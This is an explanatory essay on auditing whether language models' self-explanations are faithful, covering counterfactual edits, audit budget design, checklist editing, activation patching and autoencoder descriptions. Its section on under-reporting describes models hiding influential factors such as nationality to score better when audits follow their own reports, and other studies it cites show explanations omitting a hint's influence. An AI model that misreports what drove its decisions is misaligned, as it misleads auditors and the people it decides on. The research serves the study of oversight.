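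The same kind of test can compare self-explanations with other sources of information about a model. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent a conversation and a proposed edit to the prompt, and asked it whether the edit would change a certain behaviour of the model. Three tools for reading the model's activations did not improve the agent's predictions. Their outputs usually mentioned both the edited concept and the behaviour, but rarely a causal link between them. When an edit did change the behaviour, one tool's output stated the link in only 0.6% of cases. As with other observational evidence, the agent had to guess the cause from things that occurred together.

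### How useful explanations can contain false claims

Matton and colleagues find explanations that hide important influences, while *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* finds that explanations usually help. Both findings can be true of the same model. Suppose a lender tests its model on 100 altered applications, changing the applicant's income or debts in 90 and only the nationality in the other 10. The model's explanation is that it relies on income and debt and that nationality is irrelevant, but changing the nationality changes the decision in 8 of the 10 cases.

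| | Correct predictions without explanation | Correct predictions with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 90 changes to income or debts | 63 | 81 |
| 10 changes to nationality | 6 | 2 |
| All 100 | 69 | 83 |

The gain is (0.83 − 0.69) / (1 − 0.69), or about 45%. That is higher than the overall figure for any of the 18 models, even though the explanation contains a false claim of irrelevance and makes the observer worse at predicting the effects of nationality. In a post summarising their paper, Mayne, Kang and colleagues make the same inference as this observer. If a hiring model explains that it doesn't consider gender or race, they say, an observer would expect the same decision after someone changed the applicant's gender or race. They also stress that their positive results are averages.

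The choice of questions also explains some of the difference. The bias questions came from an earlier study that designed them to get models to hide a bias. In the income data that *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* used, misleading explanations were more common when a person's education or occupation changed, but no more common than usual when sex or race did. Results also vary between tasks. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) asked three models whether two database records described the same thing, and found that the models' explanations were often unstable and only weakly faithful.

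A loan officer can therefore reasonably use a model's explanation to guess how the model will treat similar applicants. But the officer shouldn't accept an explanation that nationality is irrelevant without changing the nationality in the application and checking whether the model's decision changes.

### Edits that change more than one thing

All these results depend on each edit changing only what it is supposed to change. Editing a separate field on a form is fairly safe, but many applications include letters, where a single fact can affect the wording in several places.

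Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, show that it can be misleading to change one detail of a model's input and attribute any change in its answer to that detail. When they changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of them. When they left the gender alone and paraphrased one sentence instead, it changed its answer in 14.1%. The difference was not statistically significant, so the first result alone is not strong evidence that gender influences the model's diagnoses.

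In their terms, every edit to a text is a compound treatment, because it changes the words as well as the fact that the auditor cares about. They recommend comparing each targeted edit with a harmless one that changes a similar share of the text. For question i, let x be the original, x′ the version with the targeted edit and x″ the paraphrase. The quantity to test is

difference = d(x, x′) − d(x, x″)

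where d measures how far apart the model's answer probabilities are. The targeted variable has an effect of its own if this difference is above zero on average, by more than chance would explain. An earlier study had concluded that medical models were sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. When Yang and colleagues repeated it with this comparison, only 5 of 120 tests were significant. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about six.

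Gender may still matter despite these results, because counting changed answers misses smaller effects, such as a fall in the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.85. It also ignores the direction of the changes, and changing the gender might mostly shift answers one way while paraphrasing shifts them both ways. Yang and colleagues found clear gender bias when they applied more sensitive measures to a task of guessing people's occupations from their biographies.

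The comparison is also unlikely to comfort a refused applicant. If a new phone number changes the score only as much as rewording the form would, the model is not especially sensitive to phone numbers, but the new number still changed the score. The contract allows for "ordinary query variation", and an auditor has to decide whether that includes rewordings or only repeated runs of the same form.

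Researchers can also find out which part of an edit matters by making the edit in several ways. Karvonen and colleagues studied a coding question that Gemma-3-27B, a Google model, got wrong in 26 of 30 attempts. The model misstated the range of numbers returned by a function whose two inputs were named "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 attempts. Not every new pair of names helped. "Upper" and "lower" also produced the error, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it, so the cause was probably names that suggest a range. An auditor can likewise try several prepaid and several contract numbers to check whether the model responds to the kind of phone or just to particular digits.

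Sometimes an edit changes the correct answer. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, describe a question about who is good at maths, in which Helen does badly on the maths part of a job interview and John does well. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered "John" and reported that identity had no influence, but its answer changed when the researchers swapped the two people's identities. They treat this as hidden reliance on gender. But if the swap exchanged the names throughout the story, Helen became the one who did well, and a careful, unbiased reader would also have changed the answer. In the nursing example, by contrast, the candidates kept their ages and skills, so nothing in the question except gender favoured the new choice.

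### Unrealistic cases and the choice of replacement

An auditor who changes one field at a time can create an applicant who couldn't exist, such as a 19-year-old with 25 years at the same employer. The model may then react to the contradiction rather than the age. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reports that Matton and colleagues' method produced medically inconsistent patients when applied to breast cancer records. The paper avoids this problem by using only pairs of real records that differ in at most two features.

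If two loan application forms differ in two features and the model gives different answers, the auditor doesn't know which feature was responsible. An auditor also can't use real records to separate the effects of features that always occur together. The better method depends on the claim. The strict claim that a feature never affects the answer covers every possible form, so it is refuted if changing only that feature changes the answer on a single form, even one that no real applicant could submit. A lender that mainly wants to know how its model treats actual customers should give more weight to realistic forms.

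The result also depends on what the auditor puts in place of the original value. In the bake sale question, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o almost always answered that they couldn't determine who was incompetent. When Matton and colleagues removed the information about wealth, both often chose the man who had asked for help. The mention of wealth had apparently made them cautious, perhaps because of safety training, although their explanations cited only the question's ambiguity. When the researchers swapped the two men's wealth, both models became more likely to choose the man who had asked for help, who was now rich, which revealed a bias. An auditor who had tried only one of these edits would have missed either the caution or the bias.

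Even for a single number, the choice of replacement can determine the result. Zhang and colleagues define a factor's influence as the share of replacement values that change the answer. The lender refused the applicant with no past default for earning $20,000, when approval required $40,000. If the auditor tries incomes of $25,000, $30,000, $35,000 and $60,000, only the last changes the decision, so income has an influence of 0.25. If the auditor tries $50,000, $60,000, $70,000 and $80,000, all four change it, so the influence is 1. When Zhang and colleagues tried different ways of writing the edits, the average faithfulness scores barely changed, but the estimates for individual factors changed noticeably. An audit report should therefore list the replacement values beside each result.

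### Influences that appear only in combination

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that changing one factor at a time can miss influences, as it did for the applicant with both a low income and a past default. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical as the number of factors grows.

Experimenters can use the model's explanation to choose which combination to try. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026), a study of matching patients to clinical trials, proposes a standard it calls self-faithfulness. Under this standard, if a decision-maker identifies certain conditions as pivotal, changing them should change the decision. For example, if a model rejects a patient because a trial accepts only stage IV cancer, it should accept the same patient at stage IV. The test covers the whole set of conditions that the decision relied on. An explanation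 that named both the low income and the past default would pass, because correcting both leads to approval, but one that named only the income would fail.

But if the auditor changes every named condition at once, an explanation that added the weekday to the list would also pass. The auditor can catch this by restoring each condition in turn. If the decision stays the same when the weekday returns to Monday, the weekday did not contribute to it.

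### How much random variation to allow

The number of runs an auditor needs depends on how much the model's scores vary when the input stays the same. Suppose the loan model's scores for an identical form have a standard deviation of 0.03. If an auditor submits each of two versions 20 times, the difference between the averages has a standard error of 0.03 × √(2/20), or about 0.0095. A gap of 0.02 is about twice the standard error, so it is probably real. Detecting a smaller gap takes more runs. An auditor who checks 20 irrelevant fields at the 5% significance threshold should expect about one false alarm, and should repeat any surprising result on new forms.

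Karvonen and colleagues set their limits much further apart. They collected 30 responses to each prompt and counted an edit as having an effect if it changed the frequency of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if the change was at most 15 points. They left out the cases in between. With 30 responses per prompt, the standard error of such a difference can be as high as 13 points, so an observed change of 50 points is very unlikely to be due to chance. But "no effect" here means only that they observed no large effect, a standard too lenient for a lender checking the influence of nationality.

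An input feature can affect a model's decisions even if a test of that feature finds no change. Suppose an auditor edits the nationality on 100 randomly chosen applications and no decision changes. The true share of affected applicants could still be about 3%, since about one in twenty audits of this size would miss a share that large.

Randomness in a model's answers also limits how much any explanation can help an observer predict them. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* estimated that an observer who knew the most likely answer of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B to every question would achieve a gain of 78%. The actual gain was 36%, so randomness accounts for about a third of the gap between the actual gain and 100%.

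The auditor also has to decide what counts as the same answer. Zhang and colleagues compared answers by exact text match after minor normalisation. In one case a model answered "Not provided in the text", and the answer changed no matter which of ten paragraphs they edited. They conclude that the answer depended on all ten. But in some cases the model may still have declined to answer, only in different words.

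### When under-reporting pays

These checks are expensive. Auditing a single application with 20 fields, three replacement values per field and 20 runs of each version takes 1,220 runs, including 20 of the original. An auditor could save money by starting with the factors that the model reports as important. Teofili and colleagues use models' own explanations this way to guide a more reliable method, reducing its cost by up to a factor of ten.

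This is sensible if the report is an honest attempt, but it can cause trouble when a good result is rewarded. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) inserted words into questions and trained two small models with a reward for mentioning an inserted word if and only if it had changed the answer. The correlation between a word's influence on the answer and whether the model mentioned it rose from near zero to as much as 0.66. The improvement carried over to new sets of questions, but much less well to a different kind of edit. Cheah and colleagues checked every inserted word, whether or not the model had mentioned it. Zhang and colleagues show what can go wrong when the report determines which factors are checked.

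In their setup, a model reports a number pⱼ between 0 and 1 for each factor j, and the factor's true influence is Δⱼ. The auditor has the budget to check k factors and makes n edits for each. The model loses points according to the squared difference between its report and the measured influence. If the auditor divides the checks in proportion to the reported importance, the model's expected score is

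U = −Σ k × (pⱼ / Σ pₗ) × [(pⱼ − Δⱼ)² + Δⱼ(1 − Δⱼ)/n]

The fraction pⱼ / Σ pₗ is factor j's share of the total reported importance. The first term in the square brackets is the penalty for a false report. The second is a penalty for noise, which applies even when the report is true, because a few edits give only an imprecise measure of the influence.

Suppose there are two factors, income and nationality, each with a true influence of 0.5. The auditor checks one factor with three edits. The measured influence can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so an honest report of 0.5 is always slightly wrong. The noise penalty is 0.5 × 0.5 / 3, or about 0.083. Each factor has an even chance of being the one checked, so honesty scores

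U = −(0.5 × 0.083 + 0.5 × 0.083) ≈ −0.083

A model that reports zero for both factors triggers no checks under this rule and scores 0, which is higher than it would score by reporting truthfully. The scoring rule would favour honest reports if the checks didn't depend on what the model reports.

An auditor could easily spot a report of all zeros, but a model can also score higher by reporting just one factor as zero. Suppose income has an influence of 1 and nationality has an influence of 0.5. Income then has no noise penalty, because every edit to it changes the answer. The honest report scores −0.028, since a third of the checks fall on nationality. A report that gives income correctly and nationality as zero scores 0. This report looks plausible, but it hides the factor that a lender most needs to know about.

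Adding a bonus to the model's score for each factor it reports creates the opposite problem. If a factor has no influence and the bonus is B, a report of p scores B − p² whenever the auditor checks it. This is positive for any p between zero and √B, so the model can raise its score by reporting influences that don't exist.

Zhang and colleagues' solution is to reserve part of the budget for checks that don't depend on the report. With m factors and a reserved share α, the expected number of checks on factor j is

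α × k/m + (1 − α) × k × pⱼ / Σ pₗ

Every factor now has a minimum audit rate of α × k/m, even if the model reports it as irrelevant. In the first example, with two influences of 0.5, a silent model faces α checks on average, each costing it 0.25 for the false report plus 0.083 for noise. Its score is therefore −α × 0.333:

| Reserved share of the budget | Honest report | Silence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.083 | 0 |
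| 10% | −0.083 | −0.033 |
| 25% | −0.083 | −0.083 |
| 50% | −0.083 | −0.167 |

Honesty is the better strategy when the reserved share is above 25%. Making ten edits per check instead of three reduces the noise penalty and lowers this threshold to about 9%.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a reserved share of 10% is usually enough. They simulated a model that always chose the report with the best expected score, using influences measured in 4,000 cases. When the choice of checks depended on the report, the model hid 36.9% of all factors. About 98% of its reports were truthful when 10% of the budget was reserved, and all were truthful when the choice of checks didn't depend on the report at all. The reserved share probably needs to be larger in the example because both influences are 0.5, where the noise penalty is highest.

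Their proof compares honesty only with complete silence, and hiding one factor can be harder to deter. In the second example, honesty scores higher than silence once the reserved share is above about 4%. But at 10%, hiding only the nationality still scores higher than honesty (−0.017 compared with −0.029). The lender would have to reserve more than 18% for honesty to score higher than hiding the nationality.

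Current models don't seem to exploit these rules much on their own. Zhang and colleagues gave five Qwen and DeepSeek models a choice of reports. When told the expected reward for each report, the models nearly always hid everything if the checks followed the report, and told the truth if they didn't. When given only a description of the rules, they adapted much less. But training that rewards high audit scores could favour under-reporting even if the model never works out the incentive.

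The minimum rate can vary by factor. Zhang and colleagues suggest setting it higher for factors that are critical to safety or that models have often under-reported. A lender could devote most of its reserved checks to nationality, sex and their likely proxies, and use the model's report to choose the rest.

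## Experiments that change stated reasoning or internal states

Changing the nationality on a form can show that nationality affects the score, but not how. Models often fill in a checklist or write out their reasoning before deciding, and the decision seems to follow from what they wrote. This suggests a stronger claim, that the written reasons or some internal variable produce the decision. To test this, researchers keep the form the same and change the written reasons or the internal variable.

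### Editing a written checklist

Suppose the lender's model must fill in a checklist before it decides, answering whether the applicant earns at least $40,000 and whether the applicant's record is free of past defaults. The model should approve only if both answers are yes. If the checklist is a complete mediator, the graph is form → checklist → decision, with no arrow from the form straight to the decision. An auditor can take an approved application, change the second answer to "no", and ask the model to decide again. If the model decides by the checklist, it must now refuse.

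Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, ran this kind of test on eight open models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They chose tasks in which a fixed rule gives the decision from the checklist, so that every edit has one correct result. For each task, they counted how often a model's decision followed from its own checklist, and how often this was true both before and after the edit. The averages were:

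| Task | What the model writes first | Consistent before the edit | Consistent before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers | True-or-false rubric with weights | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| Checking factual claims | Answers to yes-or-no questions | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Checking statements against a table | A query on the table | 0.24 | 0.14 |

In the fact-checking task, the models looked consistent about three-quarters of the time, but nearly two-thirds of that consistency disappeared after the edit. For some models, the drop was about 60% of all cases. The small drop in the table task isn't a good sign, because the models' decisions rarely matched their queries even before the edit.

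A model might fail to update because it ignores the checklist or because it can't apply the rule, for example because it adds up the rubric weights incorrectly. Somov and colleagues therefore had the models pass the checklist to a program that applied the rule. The gap between the two measures then fell below 0.03 in most cases. They conclude that the problem is largely computational, but the program also stops the model from deciding straight from the input, which could itself have narrowed the gap. In another task, about what a piece of code returns, larger Qwen models followed the edited reasoning less often than some smaller models did. Somov and colleagues think the larger models worked out the answer from the code itself, which would mean they ignored the written steps.

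Stronger instructions helped much less than the program. When the prompt described the rubric as the most reliable source of information, the share of consistent cases in the grading task rose from 0.52 to 0.63 for Qwen-3 8B but fell from 0.27 to 0.17 for Llama-3.1 8B. Training Qwen-3 8B to prefer answers that followed the edited rubric raised the model's share to 0.73.

An ordinary program that computes the decision from the checklist is attractive to a lender because the form can then affect the decision only through the checklist. But nationality could still affect how the model fills in the checklist, so the auditor would also have to change the nationality on the form and see whether the answers change.

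### Why hiding the input changes the result

Sun, Nogueira and colleagues (2026), in *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction*, found that a model's answers can depend heavily on what it has written. Each puzzle lists which variables are correlated or independent, and the model must decide whether a causal claim follows, such as "A and C have a common effect". Several causal graphs usually fit the listed facts, as they did for the prepaid phone, and the claim counts as true only if it holds in all of them. The model first writes a summary of these graphs, with an arrow wherever they all agree on the direction and a plain line wherever they don't, then checks the claim against it. For Qwen3.5-27B, this raised F₁, a measure of accuracy on the true claims, from 77.5 to 86.5.

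To test whether the answer depends on the graph, Sun and colleagues gave the model a correct graph for each of 192 puzzles. They then replaced it with another valid graph under which the claim had the opposite truth value. As a control, they kept the correct graph and only listed its parts in a different order.

| | Answer switched to match the new graph | Answer changed in the control |
|---|---|---|
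| Puzzle text hidden | 90.1% | 1.0% |
| Puzzle text shown | 28.1% | 3.1% |

The model and the edits are the same in both rows, so the difference comes from whether the prompt included the puzzle. This also explains most of the apparent conflict with Somov and colleagues, who left the input in the prompt. When the text is hidden, the graph is the only information available, so a high figure shows that the model can read and use a graph. If the text is visible, it contradicts the new graph, and the model has to choose between them.

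A model that follows the input in such a conflict may be acting reasonably. If the form shows a clean credit history and the checklist contradicts it, a careful loan officer would trust the form. The result also doesn't show that the checklist has no effect in ordinary use, when it agrees with the form and either might be enough to determine the decision. The same problem arose with the earlier applicant who had both a low income and a past default, because removing one cause left the other in place.

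An auditor can learn more by also changing the form and leaving the checklist alone. Here are three imaginary models that decide on applicants with good incomes:

| Form | Checklist | Uses only the checklist | Uses only the form | Refuses if either shows a default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No default | No default | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| No default | Default | Refuse | Approve | Refuse |
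| Default | No default | Approve | Refuse | Refuse |
| Default | Default | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

All three models behave identically when the form and the checklist agree. Adding a default to the checklist identifies the model that uses only the form. But the model in the last column also passes that test, even though its graph has an arrow from the form straight to the decision. The auditor can find that arrow only by adding a default to the form while the checklist still shows none.

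### Interchange interventions

A stated graph may also describe variables that the model never writes down. Researchers use activation patching, which copies activations from one run of the model into another, to test whether an internal state plays the role that the graph gives to one of its variables.

The Stanford AI Lab illustrates the method with a small network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network first adds the first two numbers to get an intermediate sum, and then adds the third. The test has five steps:

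1. Run the hypothesised graph on 1, 3 and 5. The intermediate sum is 4 and the output is 9.
2. Run the graph on 4, 5 and 6. The intermediate sum is 9 and the output is 15.
3. Run the graph on 1, 3 and 5 again, but set the intermediate sum to 9. The output is now 9 + 5 = 14.
4. Do the same in the network. Record the activation that is supposed to hold the intermediate sum during the run on 4, 5 and 6, and copy it into the run on 1, 3 and 5.
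5. Compare the outputs. If the network also gives 14, this supports the hypothesis.

The swap is called an interchange intervention. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the output the graph predicts. A network can add perfectly and still score low on this measure if it computes its answers in a different way from the graph.

For the loan model, the hypothesis might be that an internal state H holds the part of the score that comes from income, 0.50 − 0.005 × I, and that the model then adds 0.50 for a past default. Take one applicant with an income of $60,000 and no past default, who scores 0.20, and another with an income of $20,000 and a past default, who scores 0.90. Copying H from the second run into the first could give several results:

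| Score after the swap | What H seems to carry |
|---|---|
| 0.40 | The income part |
| 0.70 | The past default |
| 0.90 | The whole score |
| 0.20 | Nothing that affects the score |

A probe might read the applicant's income from H in all four cases, so the swap provides information that a probe can't. One pair of applicants isn't enough to test the hypothesis, which covers every pair.

If every swap gives the predicted result, the graph is a causal abstraction of the network. Formally, there must be a map τ from the network's states to the values of the graph's variables such that

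τ(network after the swap) = graph after the matching intervention

for every intervention on the graph. In a large network, a variable such as income is often spread across many neurons. Researchers therefore usually apply a second, reversible map φ, which re-expresses the activations as a new list of numbers. They swap some of those numbers and then use φ⁻¹ to turn the result back into activations. In the most common method, φ is linear, and a training procedure searches for the version that gives the highest accuracy.

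### Several graphs can pass the same test

Suppose a lender sends an application to a human reviewer if it has exactly one of two problems, a low income or a past default. A model could decide this by checking that there is at least one problem and that there are not two. It could also check for "low income only" and "past default only", and send the application if either is true. These two procedures always give the same answer but have different intermediate steps.

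Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained tiny networks on this function, known as exclusive or. The networks were small enough that they could search the possible explanations extensively. In one network, they tested two candidate algorithms. 159 ways of matching the algorithms' steps to neurons passed every interchange test, including at least one for each algorithm. They also found 85 circuits, meaning parts of the network that give the right answers on their own. Each circuit had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations.

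The problem grew with network size. When Méloux and colleagues widened the two hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Language models do many tasks, so they might have fewer competing explanations than the toy networks suggest. But the researchers also found 3,209 circuits in the last layers of a larger network for distinguishing handwritten zeros from ones. They argue that anyone who thinks the problem goes away at larger scales has to show why.

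This matters more for some uses than for others. If a lender only wants to predict decisions, any explanation that predicts them correctly will do. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. But if a model's explanation includes the claim that it "first checks for a low income", passing the test doesn't establish that claim, because a graph without that step may also pass.

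### Maps that do the calculation themselves

The test also depends on how flexible the map φ is. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that with no limit on the map, any network can match any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions, including that different inputs produce different internal states and that, for every output, some internal state makes the later layers produce it. Roughly, a sufficiently flexible map can then recover the input from the internal state, compute the graph's variables itself, and select an internal state that leads to the required output. The high score makes it look as if the network performs this calculation, when it actually happens in the map.

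Sutter and colleagues confirmed this with language models that had random weights. The models couldn't identify which person in a sentence receives something, but flexible maps still reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on that task. An auditor with such a map could wrongly conclude that a model uses the income-then-default graph, even if the model had never learned anything about loans.

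Restricting the search to linear maps avoids this result, but it assumes that the model stores information linearly, and there is growing evidence that models store some concepts in other ways. *Parasite Features*, a paper from November 2026, finds that even linear maps can link causally unrelated features in a way that imitates the variable in the hypothesis. It also describes a more flexible map that made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural.

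One partial check is to compare how complex the map must be for different networks. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, simpler maps were enough later in training. A graph therefore has some support if it fits a trained model through a simple map but fits a random model only through a complicated one.

### States the model never reaches

Patching can create impossible internal states, just as editing one field on a form can describe an applicant who could not exist. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. Suppose a network's natural states lie within a circle of radius r around the origin, with (r, 0) and (0, r) on its edge. Taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the centre and therefore outside the circle, even though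 both coordinates came from natural states. Grant and colleagues also tested three popular intervention methods and found that all of them produced states outside the model's usual range.

This is harmless for many purposes if the later layers ignore the difference. If W is the next layer's weight matrix, h is the natural state and v is the unnatural part of the change, then Wv = 0 implies W(h + v) = Wh. But an unnatural state can also activate a part of the network that no ordinary input would. In one of Grant and colleagues' examples, a unit in a small network computes

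max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The natural states are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for class A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for class B. The unit gives zero for all four. Suppose a researcher tries to change the network's answer from B to A by adding the average difference between the classes, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The state (0, 0, 1, 0) becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the unit gives 0.5. The answer changes to A, as the researcher predicted, but only because of a unit that never responds to natural examples of either class. The experiment shows that the edit can cause the answer, but it doesn't show how the network normally reaches it.

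A patch that creates an unnatural state might also change the model's behaviour in contexts that weren't tested, even if it seems safe on the tested inputs. Grant and colleagues suggest adding a penalty during the search for a map to keep patched states close to natural ones. In a test on a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty reduced the divergence from natural states without lowering accuracy. They don't claim that this removes the problem, since even a small divergence could activate a hidden pathway.

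### An expert's opinion that the explanation leaves out

When choosing which internal state to change, researchers often pick the one that best represents the concept they are interested in. How well a state represents a concept is a poor guide to how much changing it will affect the output. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) compared how well sets of features matched a model's activations with how much the output changed when those features were removed. A better-than-median match raised the probability of a larger-than-median effect by only 8% in relative terms.

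*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) tested several kinds of internal evidence in a case where one cause of the model's answer was known. Models answered 2,116 multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a claim that an expert had chosen a particular option, which was always wrong. The claim made models much more likely to choose that option. The model then had to complete an explanation of why it had chosen that option.

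| Model | Rise in choosing the named option | Explanations that attributed the answer to the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.3 points | 1.75% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.8 points | 0.43% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 points | 6.43% |

A smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, also mentioned the expert in fewer than 2% of its explanations, although the sentence had a weaker effect on its answers. Qwen3-8B mentioned the expert more often when it had rejected the advice (16.7%) than when it had followed it (3.1%). Explanations were limited to 48 tokens, and a few broke off just before they would have named the expert, so a higher limit might have raised these rates slightly.

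These results show that the explanations omit a major influence, but not whether the process that writes them uses information about the expert. That process might make up a plausible reason from the answer alone, or the expert's opinion might affect the wording without being mentioned. To investigate this, Eftekharizadeh kept the answer the same and changed which wrong option the expert had supposedly chosen, so that any effect on the explanation couldn't come from a change in the answer.

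#### Three favourable results and their controls

Eftekharizadeh looked for three signs that the explanation uses the expert's opinion, and designed a control for each:

| Sign | Favourable result | Control | Result of the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution: a few components carry most of the effect | They recover 2.42 times as much as random components on one set of questions | Repeat the comparison on a separate set | 1.85 times, below the required 2 |
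| Transport: copying activations from the answering run changes the explanation | A shift of 0.194 | Copy activations from a run in which the expert chose another option | A shift of 0.189 |
| Recoverability: the activations reveal which option the expert chose | A fitted model explains 94% to 97% of the variation | Fit the same model to scrambled labels and compare the effects of both | The scrambled version reproduces 61% to 76% of the strongest effect |

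The effect was also too small compared with its spread for attribution. Components that matter for writing any fluent text can look important in such a test, even if they are unrelated to the expert.

For transport, inserting the copied activations caused a shift of 0.194, but activations from a run with a different opinion caused almost the same shift. Most of the effect therefore comes from inserting another run's activations, rather than from carrying the expert's opinion into the explanation. In a better-matched comparison, the part that depended on the expert's choice was indistinguishable from zero. Activations from a run that named a nonexistent option had an effect ten times as large as the real one.

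The recoverability test went furthest. Eftekharizadeh estimated a direction v in the activations that distinguishes one option from another, and then erased it from the activation h:

h′ = h − (h · v)v

An effect of 1 would equal the shift in the explanation's next-word probabilities that comes from changing the expert's choice in the prompt. The largest effect, in Llama-3.2-3B, was 0.0028, or 0.28% of that shift. This was small but clearly above zero, and larger than the effect of a random direction with a similar statistical shape. A researcher who used only the random direction as a control would have concluded that the explanation uses the expert's opinion.

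For the scrambled control, Eftekharizadeh randomly relabelled the options for each question and fitted a new direction in the same way, so the direction no longer had any consistent connection to the expert's choice. Erasing it still produced 61% to 76% of the original effect, which failed the criterion set in advance that this share be reliably below half. The scrambled edits were about the same size as the real ones, so their size doesn't explain the result. Scrambling also changes which options appear together in the fitted data, so the comparison is a demanding test but doesn't perfectly isolate the expert's choice.

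The other two models failed for different reasons. Qwen3-1.7B showed no detectable effect. In Qwen3-8B, replacing the activation along v with its value under the other opinion had an effect only about 0.01% as large as the natural shift, and the controls failed there too.

#### The result that passed

In Llama-3.2-1B, replacing the activation along v had an effect of 0.00047, with a 95% interval from 0.00020 to 0.00075. The result met all the criteria set in advance. However, the replacement was a roughly three times larger edit than the scrambled control and twelve times larger than the random one, and a larger edit might have a larger effect whatever information it carries. When Eftekharizadeh erased the direction instead, the edits were similar in size, but there was no clear effect.

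A second problem affects all the models. The answer under discussion stayed the same, so changing the expert's choice also changed whether the expert agreed with that answer. Even a perfectly matched effect might therefore come from the disagreement rather than from the particular option the expert chose. Eftekharizadeh reported the pass with both explanations and didn't change the criteria afterwards.

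#### "Not established" is not "absent"

The explanations might still use the expert's opinion despite the failed tests. Each test changed certain activations in a certain way, so it could have missed information that was spread over several words, stored non-linearly, or carried by components that the tests didn't cover. Eftekharizadeh also chose the layer where the expert's choice was easiest to read. That was a very early layer, close to the words of the prompt, and later processing might not depend on it.

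The small size of the effects supports this caution. Changing the expert's choice in the prompt shifts the probabilities for the explanation's next word, and the strongest tested edit produced less than a third of one percent of that shift. Most of the expert's influence must therefore take some route that the edit didn't block, though that influence may reflect only whether the expert agrees with the answer.

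A few failed searches can't prove that an explanation makes no use of some information, because that is a claim of irrelevance. But the failures do show that the favourable results in the table were not good evidence of use, since similar results appeared when the relevant information was missing.

A lender can edit the form instead if it only wants to check whether an explanation fits the model's decisions. It doesn't need to know what information was active while the model wrote the explanation.

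### Descriptions that identify a state without explaining it

Natural language autoencoders, which researchers at the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2026, turn a language model's internal states, or activations, into readable text. One copy of the model, the verbaliser, turns an activation into a short description. A second copy, the reconstructor, reconstructs the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for closer reconstructions. For three Claude models, the reconstructions captured about 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

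Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a good reconstruction shows only that the description contains enough information to pick out the activation, not that the description is true. They imagine a state described as active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as "the model deciding to soften bad news". Those two words may be enough to reconstruct the activation. If so, we could delete the part about bad news, or replace it with a false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, and the reconstruction might be just as good.

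They contrast this with an experiment on Claude Haiku 3.5. Asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model answered "Austin", and researchers found a feature for Texas that became active before the answer. When they suppressed it and inserted a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This tested whether the Texas feature affected the answer, because the model would probably have kept answering "Austin" if the feature had played no part. A reconstruction score involves no such prediction. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas, but only the first suggests how the model got from the question to the answer.

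The developers' own experiments provide some evidence on this point. Removing individual true claims from the descriptions harmed the reconstruction more than removing false ones. But removing false claims related to the text did more harm than removing unrelated false claims, which suggests that a false claim can improve the score if it is related to the text. The results were noisy, and the experiments tested only claims about the text that the model had read, not claims about what the model was doing with it.

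One objection is that the descriptions can be used to control the model. In a task about rhyming, the developers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description, reconstructed activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then ended its line with "mouse" about half the time. This is good evidence that the state affects the choice of rhyme. Šekrst and Geld reply that the evidence comes from the intervention, and that a high reconstruction score alone wouldn't have provided it.

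The developers largely agree, and they treat the descriptions as hypotheses to check by other methods. Šekrst and Geld worry that these checks are weakest where the tool would be most useful, such as finding out whether a model believes it is being tested. Making a test more realistic changes the descriptions in the expected direction, which shows that some internal state responds to the difference. But a state that merely detects artificial-looking prompts would respond the same way.

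They propose separating the part of a description that identifies a state from the part that describes its role, and marking the second part as a hypothesis until an intervention has tested it. The rhyming experiment suggests an easy way to test it. Suppose a state in the loan model is described as "mentions of unpaid bills, which raise the score". An auditor can change "raise" to "lower" and reconstruct the activation again. If the reconstruction stays the same, the original reconstruction score provided no support for the claim about raising. If it changes, the auditor can add the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activations and see whether the loan score falls. A more direct test is to remove the state on forms that mention unpaid bills. If the loan score doesn't change, the description may be right about when the state is active, but the auditor has no evidence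 that the state raises the score.
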